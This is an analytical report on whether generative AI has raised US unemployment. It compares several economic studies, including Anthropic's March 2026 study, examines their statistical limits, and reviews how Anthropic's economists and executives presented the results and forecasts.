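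They then widened the definition of unemployment to include graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The test addresses a weakness in the official rate and includes people who have never worked, but it still leaves out graduates who went back to school because they couldn't find a job.

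Dallas Fed economist Tucker Smith argues in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (September 2026) that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people can. This need not raise graduates' unemployment if they find work in other positions.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a simpler comparison in *Class of 2026* (2026) that supports the skeptical side. Unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young workers without a degree, who are considerably less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. The institute infers that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market. This is a reasonable argument against AI as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on top of a general slowdown.

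### Lower pay instead of lost jobs

Employers could also respond to AI by paying less, which would leave unemployment unchanged. Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, report evidence of this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, using Anthropic's usage data. They compared high- and low-exposure occupations from 2015 to 2025, among 321 that they could match across datasets. In high-exposure occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

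The pattern across workers makes this explanation less convincing. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners, but computer programmers, the most exposed occupation in Anthropic's ranking, are well paid. The "before" period also includes the pandemic, when pay in many low-wage jobs rose unusually fast, so some of the later difference could be a return to normal.

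Apollo's high-exposure group is also much narrower than Anthropic's. It includes only occupations that score at least 0.5, and Edlich and Slok count 5.8 million affected workers, about 3% of the labor force. Their employment result is somewhat reassuring about jobs with the heaviest Claude use, but employment can hold steady while people who have left those jobs struggle to find new ones.

### How the designs differ

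| Study | Exposure measure | Comparison | Ages | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude use on feasible tasks | Top quarter with the 30% at zero | All; 22–25 separately | Since November 2022 | Unemployment | Slight relative rise, not significant |
| Kaymak | AI's capabilities | More with less exposed occupations | All; young separately | Since late 2022 | Unemployment, job loss, job finding | Larger rise in exposed occupations, from slower job finding |
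| Borovičková and Macaluso | High or low AI exposure | Groups by exposure and work history | All | July 2023 to March 2026 | Rate of leaving unemployment | Larger fall among exposed workers |
| Fairlie and Wu | Occupational exposure in one test only | Recent graduates with older graduates and young non-graduates | 22–25 | Summer 2026 against the previous four years | Unemployment, official and expanded | No significant relative rise |
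| SIEPR | A 2021 index of AI exposure | Most with least exposed fifth | All | 2022 to 2026 | Unemployment | Up 0.77 and 0.85 points |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Five measures | Most with least exposed fifth | All | 2022 to early 2025 | Unemployment, exits, job switching | Up 0.30 and 0.94 points |
| Edlich and Slok | Claude use, score of 0.5 or more | High- with low-exposure occupations | All | 2015 to 2025 | Real wages, employment | Slower wage growth, no detectable employment effect |

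The choice of exposure measure alone could change the result. A capability measure like Kaymak's doesn't require that people use Claude, so a small occupation whose workers mostly use ChatGPT could count as exposed in his study and unexposed in Anthropic's. If unemployment in that occupation rose, Kaymak's estimate would go up and Anthropic's would go down. But a capability measure also includes jobs where AI is barely used, and any rise in unemployment there probably has another cause.

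The Stanford update relies on an index that Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the index may be a poor guide to which jobs language models affect.

### The Cleveland result and the one-point limit

Kaymak's finding and Anthropic's can both be right if the relative rise is smaller than about one percentage point, the smallest rise that Massenkoff and McCrory say they could detect. The two banks' estimates suggest that an effect that small is plausible.

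Morgan Stanley's 0.15 points amounts to about 256,000 people in the November 2026 labor force. If all of them came from the most exposed quarter of workers, that group's unemployment rate would be 0.6 points higher (0.15 × 4). Anthropic's comparison has a standard error of about half a point, so a rise of that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of being statistically significant.

Goldman's five-week delay gives a somewhat larger number. Suppose 0.8% of exposed workers lose or leave a job each month and 26% of those who are unemployed find one. Their unemployment rate is then 2.99%, and the average search lasts about 17 weeks. If everyone searched for five weeks longer, the monthly job-finding rate would fall to 20%, and the unemployment rate would become:

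0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 20) = 3.85%

That is a rise of 0.86 points, which the comparison would detect about 40% of the time. The estimate is generous because it applies the delay to every unemployed person in the group and assumes that searches did not get longer in unexposed jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory also published eight months before Kaymak. If job searches lengthened mostly in 2025 and 2026, as the Stanford figures weakly suggest, Massenkoff and McCrory's average since ChatGPT's release would show little of the rise.

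A relative rise of two percentage points that had lasted since late 2022 would contradict Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic's comparison would almost certainly have detected it. If the rise was under one point, Kaymak's result is better read as evidence of an effect that the March study was too imprecise to confirm or rule out.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 4.0% unemployment in November 2026 and a loss of 6,000 jobs, which is close to no change in an economy of this size. These national figures aren't broken down by occupation, so they can't show whether AI-exposed jobs have fared worse than others.

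### Percentage points or percent

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same unemployment rates, because exposed workers start from a lower rate. Suppose the rates in 2022 were 3.0% for the most exposed fifth and 5.5% for the least exposed. The increases in the Stanford update would then be:

most exposed: 0.77 ÷ 3.0 = 26%

least exposed: 0.85 ÷ 5.5 = 15%

Unemployment rose slightly less among exposed workers in percentage points, but much more as a percentage of its starting level. Percentage points are better for counting how many people are out of work, while the percent increase may be better for judging how far each group's prospects have changed from normal.

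The same arithmetic shows how job finding could worsen more for exposed workers while their unemployment rises less. The table uses invented rates.

| | Leave or lose a job each month | Find a job each month, before | Find a job each month, after | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 0.8% | 26% | 20.8% (a fifth lower) | 0.7 points |
| Unexposed group | 1.75% | 30% | 25.5% (15% lower) | 0.9 points |

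Job finding falls by a larger proportion in the exposed group, but the difference-in-differences estimate is −0.2 points. Exposed workers become unemployed less often, so each extra week of searching adds fewer people to the number unemployed. The Richmond Fed's finding on job-finding rates therefore doesn't contradict the Stanford figures on unemployment. Kaymak goes further than the Richmond Fed, finding a larger rise in unemployment itself.

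### Why graduates might show nothing

Fairlie and Wu's main comparison is between groups of people, not groups of occupations, which weakens any effect of AI exposure. Many graduates work in unexposed jobs, and some non-graduates work in exposed ones:

relative rise = effect on exposed workers × (exposed share of graduates − exposed share of the comparison group)

Suppose AI has raised unemployment by two percentage points in exposed jobs, and half of recent graduates work or seek work in such jobs, compared with a fifth of young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment would then rise by only 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 points relative to that of the young people without degrees. If half of older graduates are also in exposed jobs, recent graduates' unemployment would not rise relative to theirs unless AI raised unemployment more among the young.

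The size of the measured increase also depends on the baseline. If graduates' relative unemployment had risen by a quarter of a point each summer since 2022, it would be one point higher in summer 2026 than in summer 2022. But it would be only 0.6 points above the average of the previous four summers, because that average includes part of the rise.

Small samples add to the difficulty. If the CPS reached 1,300 recent graduates in the labor force each month and 7% were unemployed, the margin of error for one month would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Pooling June, July and August would narrow it somewhat. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against the surge in graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for 2026, but weak evidence against the smaller, occupation-specific rise that Kaymak describes.

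They also ran a test closer to his, checking whether unemployment in 2026 was related to the AI exposure of graduates' occupations and to the availability of remote work. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

### Remote work and college degrees

Remote work is a serious rival explanation because many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. According to AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026), New York Fed researchers identified remote work as the main driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates in a June study. They argue that employers have become warier of taking on beginners now that more jobs are done from home.

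This could explain part of Kaymak's result for young workers, but it fits the evidence on experienced workers less well. If employers avoid beginners because they are hard to train remotely, people with long work histories should be relatively attractive. Yet the Richmond Fed economists found the steepest fall in job finding among people with stable histories, and Goldman found the largest effect on workers aged 35 and over. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also reports that the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed jobs remains after controlling for remote work.

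Education is harder to separate from AI exposure. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) describes a three-year decline in job finding that was especially pronounced among unemployed people with a college education or of prime working age. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so if employers cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, that could also produce Kaymak's result.

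The same letter also complicates the Dallas Fed's account of young people entering work. Among people outside the labor force, the decline in job finding came mainly from those who were younger and less educated, so new graduates shut out of office jobs can't account for most of it.

Workers with at least four years of college are still underrepresented among people unemployed for six months or more, but the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) shows that the gap is shrinking. The overall long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, so the change among graduates is not part of a recent national rise.

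Kaymak's earlier research gives a reason to be cautious about blaming AI. He and Alexander Cline studied 22- to 27-year-olds and found that college graduates' advantage in finding work had been shrinking for decades. Before 2000, young graduates spent less time unemployed than people with only a high school education, but that gap has since narrowed, according to Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*. *Are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults* (2025), Conversable Economist's summary of the research, notes that graduates still have lower unemployment rates and praises Cline and Kaymak for being cautious about causes.

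Language models can't have caused a trend that began around 2000, and it could have continued after 2022 without them. But a change spread over more than two decades should be small in any four-year period, so it would not easily explain a sudden deterioration.

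## How Peter McCrory and Anthropic presented the result

On March 24, 2026, nearly three weeks after Anthropic published the study, McCrory spoke at a welcome reception for the AI+DC Summit, a half-day event for executives and policymakers that the news outlet Axios held in Washington the next day. Anthropic sponsored the reception, and the invitation page from Axios lists McCrory apart from the main speakers, under "view from the top", the heading for sponsors' segments. Anthropic was also one of the summit's seven sponsors, according to the recap by Axios (2026), which does not mention McCrory.

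In that segment, McCrory told Axios's publisher, Nicholas Johnston, that AI was spreading "much faster than past technologies in the 20th century". Axios (2026) reports that he advised policymakers to collect better data on AI adoption and to match their response to the situation as it unfolds, because policies that suit the most disruptive scenario may not suit a milder one. Axios's account doesn't include the unemployment result.

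Massenkoff and McCrory define their comparison group as workers with zero observed exposure, which is not the same as workers in physical jobs. They say only that less exposed workers are "more likely to have in-person jobs".

On the day the study came out, Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the comparison group as workers in jobs "considered AI-proof". This overstates their protection from AI, since people in those jobs may use other AI products or start using Claude later. The article also described the group as roughly 30% of occupations, but it is 30% of workers.

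### Warner's bet and the "Learning Curves" interview

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, made the most alarming jobs forecast at the summit. He put unemployment among recent college graduates at 9% and offered to bet anyone in the room that it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028. According to Munis (2026), in *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years*, Warner thought this would force "Dario, Sam" to stop fear-mongering. He meant Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), a commentary from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replied, "I'll take the bet."

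Anthropic's finding can't settle the bet, because it concerns the past and leaves out graduates who have never held a job. But other data can show whether unemployment is rising as fast as Warner's forecast implies. To go from 9% in March 2026 to 30% by the end of 2027, graduates' unemployment would have to rise by about one percentage point a month, or about four points by July. Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase that summer. The rise could come later, but if the rate were still 9% at the end of November 2026, it would then have to rise by 1.6 points a month.

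On March 24 Axios also published an interview with McCrory about a different Anthropic report, "Learning Curves", which covers more than a million Claude conversations from February. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, and differences in their tasks, countries or models didn't explain the gap. In Axios' *America's next class war*, McCrory took this to mean that people can learn to use language models better.

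Anthropic's researchers acknowledged another explanation. More sophisticated users may have signed up earlier, and people who got poor results may have given up before reaching six months. Even if practice improves results, the report measures success in conversations with Claude, not in finding or keeping a job. McCrory relied on the same evidence in July to explain why AI had not raised unemployment.

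### Hoover and Marketplace

McCrory had also discussed AI and jobs on a March 17 panel at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He asked what policymakers would do if unemployment were "spiking pretty rapidly" while workers' share of national income fell. He wanted them to agree in advance on a response that would take effect only if conditions worsened. Erik Brynjolfsson, on the same panel, said that entry-level employment was falling in highly exposed work such as software engineering and remote customer service, and that the decline had been growing since 2025. The Hoover Institution's account (2026) doesn't record McCrory presenting his own finding that no large rise in unemployment had appeared.

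In April McCrory answered questions about AI and the job market on the Marketplace podcast *Make Me Smart*. The show notes for the episode, *Anthropic's head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026), link to both the study and a 2025 Axios interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a "white-collar bloodbath". The company's economists reported no clear effect on unemployment in the study, whereas Amodei warned of a severe one in the interview.

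### The July update

In a long essay on X in July, McCrory wrote that newer government data still showed no relative increase in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. He added that he didn't "expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI.

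"No relative deterioration" sounds firmer than the March paper, which reported a slight relative increase that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The additional data can't have made the comparison much more precise. If the March estimate averaged 38 months, the update added five, and all the months were independent, the margin of error would shrink by about 6%, lowering a detection limit of one percentage point to 0.94 points. The actual improvement would be smaller because more recent months don't reduce the noise in the 2022 baseline.

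McCrory used national figures to support the comparison. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, a level consistent with full employment, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers weren't changing occupations faster than before. These figures are good evidence against mass displacement, but one would also expect them in a "low hire, low fire" labor market.

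Job postings in software engineering are more relevant, since programmers have the highest observed exposure. These postings had been recovering since May 2025 and had grown faster than the average for other jobs, as 新智元 notes in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. But they had fallen sharply after early 2022, so this growth doesn't mean they had returned to their earlier level.

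The essay also discusses US output per hour, which grew by 2.0% a year between early 2022 and early 2026, compared with 1.6% a year before the pandemic. Even if AI caused all of that acceleration, it would have raised output per hour across the economy by only about 1.6% in total over the four years. This supports McCrory's view that AI had not yet replaced a large share of American labor, although the labor savings could be much larger in a few occupations.

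McCrory conceded that young people were finding it harder to get exposed jobs. But he thought the evidence was too weak to blame AI for all of this, because the job market had cooled more since 2022 than in any earlier period on record without a recession, and a hiring slowdown affects early-career workers first.

### Why McCrory thinks unemployment has not risen

His first reason is that AI does only part of any job. Anthropic has found no occupation in O*NET in which people systematically use Claude for every task. The remaining tasks include dealing with colleagues, meeting people face to face and handling physical objects. These tasks limit how much AI can speed up the whole job, and people who are good at them become more valuable.

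This explains why whole occupations have not disappeared. It is a weaker explanation for steady unemployment, because an employer can cut staff without automating every task:

workers needed = total output ÷ output per worker

If AI takes over half the work of a ten-person team, and each person spends the time saved on the remaining half, output per worker doubles. Five people could then do the work of ten, so all ten keep their jobs only if customers want twice as much. McCrory's argument therefore also depends on demand growing or people taking on new kinds of work. He makes the second point, writing that jobs are not fixed bundles of tasks and that new technologies have historically changed what people do within them.

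His second reason is that AI still depends on human expertise. People with more knowledge of their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. They tend to make the plans and leave Claude to carry them out. McCrory also points to the benefits of six months' experience and argues that these wouldn't exist if AI were "good enough on its own".

Early adopters may differ from late adopters, which weakens the argument from experience. All this evidence also comes from people who use Claude. If a company replaces its customer service staff with an automated system, the people who lost their jobs don't appear in the data as less successful users.

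A technology can also help one worker and displace another. At a Harvard forum in September, the economist Jason Furman asked about an AI model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that the model would augment Furman and displace the assistant, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

McCrory's forecast covers only one year, and 新智元 suggests two signs that would show it was wrong. Unemployment in highly exposed jobs would diverge from unemployment in other jobs, or human expertise would matter less when AI agents carry out the work. The second sign could appear first, because it would show up in usage data before employers acted on it. McCrory also accepts that AI could speed up innovation by helping to build better AI, in which case experience so far would be a poor guide. He thinks hard-to-automate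 tasks in research or software production might limit the pace.

### Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. But at Axios's previous Washington summit, in September 2025, he said the outcome wasn't certain: "When an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure" (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025). In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into than earlier technologies did.

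Amodei was more optimistic in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Fortune (2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. By the formula above, everyone would keep their job only if demand for the work also grew about tenfold. Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than past technologies, so jobs could disappear before demand catches up. A month later he said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

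Three forecasts now stand on the record, for different groups and dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | US unemployment could reach 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| Warner | March 2026 | Unemployment among recent graduates reaches 30–35% | Before 2028 |
| McCrory | July 2026 | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 |

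Amodei and McCrory could both be right if unemployment stays low until July 2027 and then rises to 10% by May 2030. Compared with the 4.0% rate of November 2026, that would mean about 10 million more unemployed people. They disagree about the early part of Amodei's range, since 10% unemployment by mid-2027 because of AI would prove McCrory wrong.

The March study could not refute Amodei, because all its data came from before the earliest date in his forecast. It can still make the forecast less likely. Suppose someone initially gives it a 30% chance of coming true. If it is true, there is an even chance that a study in early 2026 would already find a significant rise. If it is false, the study would find no such rise 95% of the time. After the study finds none, the chance becomes:

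(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 18%

But if most of the displacement was going to come after 2026, the study would probably have found nothing either way. Replacing the 0.50 with 0.90 gives 29%, barely below 30%. How much the result counts against Amodei therefore depends mostly on how early the job losses he expects should have begun.

Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in exposed occupations should already have started to diverge. His argument holds for people who lose such jobs, but not for graduates whom employers never hire. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs most concerns those graduates.

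Anthropic has since avoided choosing between the two men's views. In September it published three scenarios for the economy in 2030 without indicating which it thought most likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Euronews reported the scenarios under the headline *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). In July the company's chief economist had signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", with more than 200 other economists. One of its organizers, Anton Korinek, told Lichtenberg (2026) that it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". McCrory made his one-year forecast with more confidence than that, though he too calls the longer-term future uncertain.

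### How the result entered policy debates

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework for responding to job losses (Anthropic, 2026) cites Massenkoff and McCrory, together with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, as evidence that entry-level workers in exposed occupations have had weaker employment growth. It does not mention the study's main result, that unemployment showed no systematic rise. The citation is also loose, because Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often young people started jobs in exposed occupations, not employment growth, and the 14% decline they found was barely significant.

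The framework nevertheless uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger for action. At around 5%, Anthropic recommends preparations such as training grants, wage insurance for people who take lower-paid work, and investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At around 10%, it would support expanded unemployment insurance and regulation to slow displacement, provided the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, governments might need new taxes and permanent income support, but Anthropic is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

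This trigger could miss the harm to young workers that the framework opens with. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking governments to also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income. The trigger could also be met for reasons unrelated to AI, since unemployment reached 10% after the 2007–2009 recession. The comparison in the March study could help distinguish AI-driven unemployment from that caused by a recession. If the exposed quarter of workers accounted for the whole rise from 4% to 10%, their unemployment rate would rise by about 24 percentage points. The study's method would detect that increase long before it was complete.

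Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, cited the result in support of a more cautious position before a Senate subcommittee on employment on July 29. In her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), she says the evidence does not yet show broad job losses from AI. She writes that the Anthropic and Stanford studies found fewer people in their early twenties getting AI-exposed jobs, but that neither found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

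Her summary is accurate but makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors used payroll records, which cover people who have jobs, so their study could not have found a rise in unemployment. Only the Anthropic study tested for one, and it could have missed a rise smaller than about one percentage point.

Palagashvili also says that both studies could miss a change among self-employed people without staff. Between 2022–23 and 2025, their number rose by 20% in the ten most exposed occupations and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some may have taken an opportunity that AI created and others may have failed to find a payroll job, but the CPS counts them all as employed. She warns that her figures do not show that AI caused the increase.

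### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects McCrory's team measures. A finding that AI has not raised unemployment could reassure employers who are considering Claude and weaken the case for regulation. But predictions of mass unemployment also make the product look capable, so we can't infer from the company's interests which way its research might be biased.

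McCrory has acknowledged the conflict. At Harvard he said he wanted to help Anthropic understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions. His team is exploring whether the company can steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them, though he doesn't know if this is possible. If Anthropic follows the team's advice, the team will be measuring the effects of decisions it helped make.

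Anthropic also pays for some of the events where its staff speak. Besides the two March events, it sponsored an Axios summit for federal and local officials on June 9, as Axios (2026) discloses. Axios labeled McCrory's March conversation as sponsor content, so attentive readers could distinguish it from interviews by Axios's reporters. Anthropic may also influence other people's research, since the team funds outside work, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page.

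Anthropic's openness about its data is the best safeguard. It has released the exposure scores for tasks and occupations, and the CPS is public, so an outside economist can repeat the unemployment comparison or change the cutoffs. Yin and Ogut used Anthropic's data to criticize measures built on it, as did Mouchel and his coauthors. But outsiders can't inspect the underlying conversations, so they have to trust the company's classifier and counts. Studies that measure exposure without Claude data, such as the Stanford update and Kaymak's, are a better check on the company, although those two disagree with each other.

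Massenkoff and McCrory also list the hiring slowdown among young workers as a key finding, in the same sentence as the unemployment result, which suggests they were not trying to bury bad news. Some of their wording does downplay possible effects, however. They write that they are laying the groundwork "before meaningful effects have emerged", although they could have missed a rise of half a percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate, which would be more than 200,000 people.

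Two of the four outside researchers who commented on drafts, Martha Gimbel and Anders Humlum, coauthored studies that Palagashvili cites as finding little effect from AI. Both were well qualified, but a researcher who had found large effects might have asked harder questions about what the method could miss.

Anthropic writes that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story" and supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill that Palagashvili backs, would add questions about AI use to the CPS. Because the CPS surveys the same households more than once, economists could then check whether people who used AI at work were more likely to become unemployed later, without relying on Claude data. The bill would also create a channel for AI companies to share adoption data with statistical agencies, but participation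 would be voluntary.
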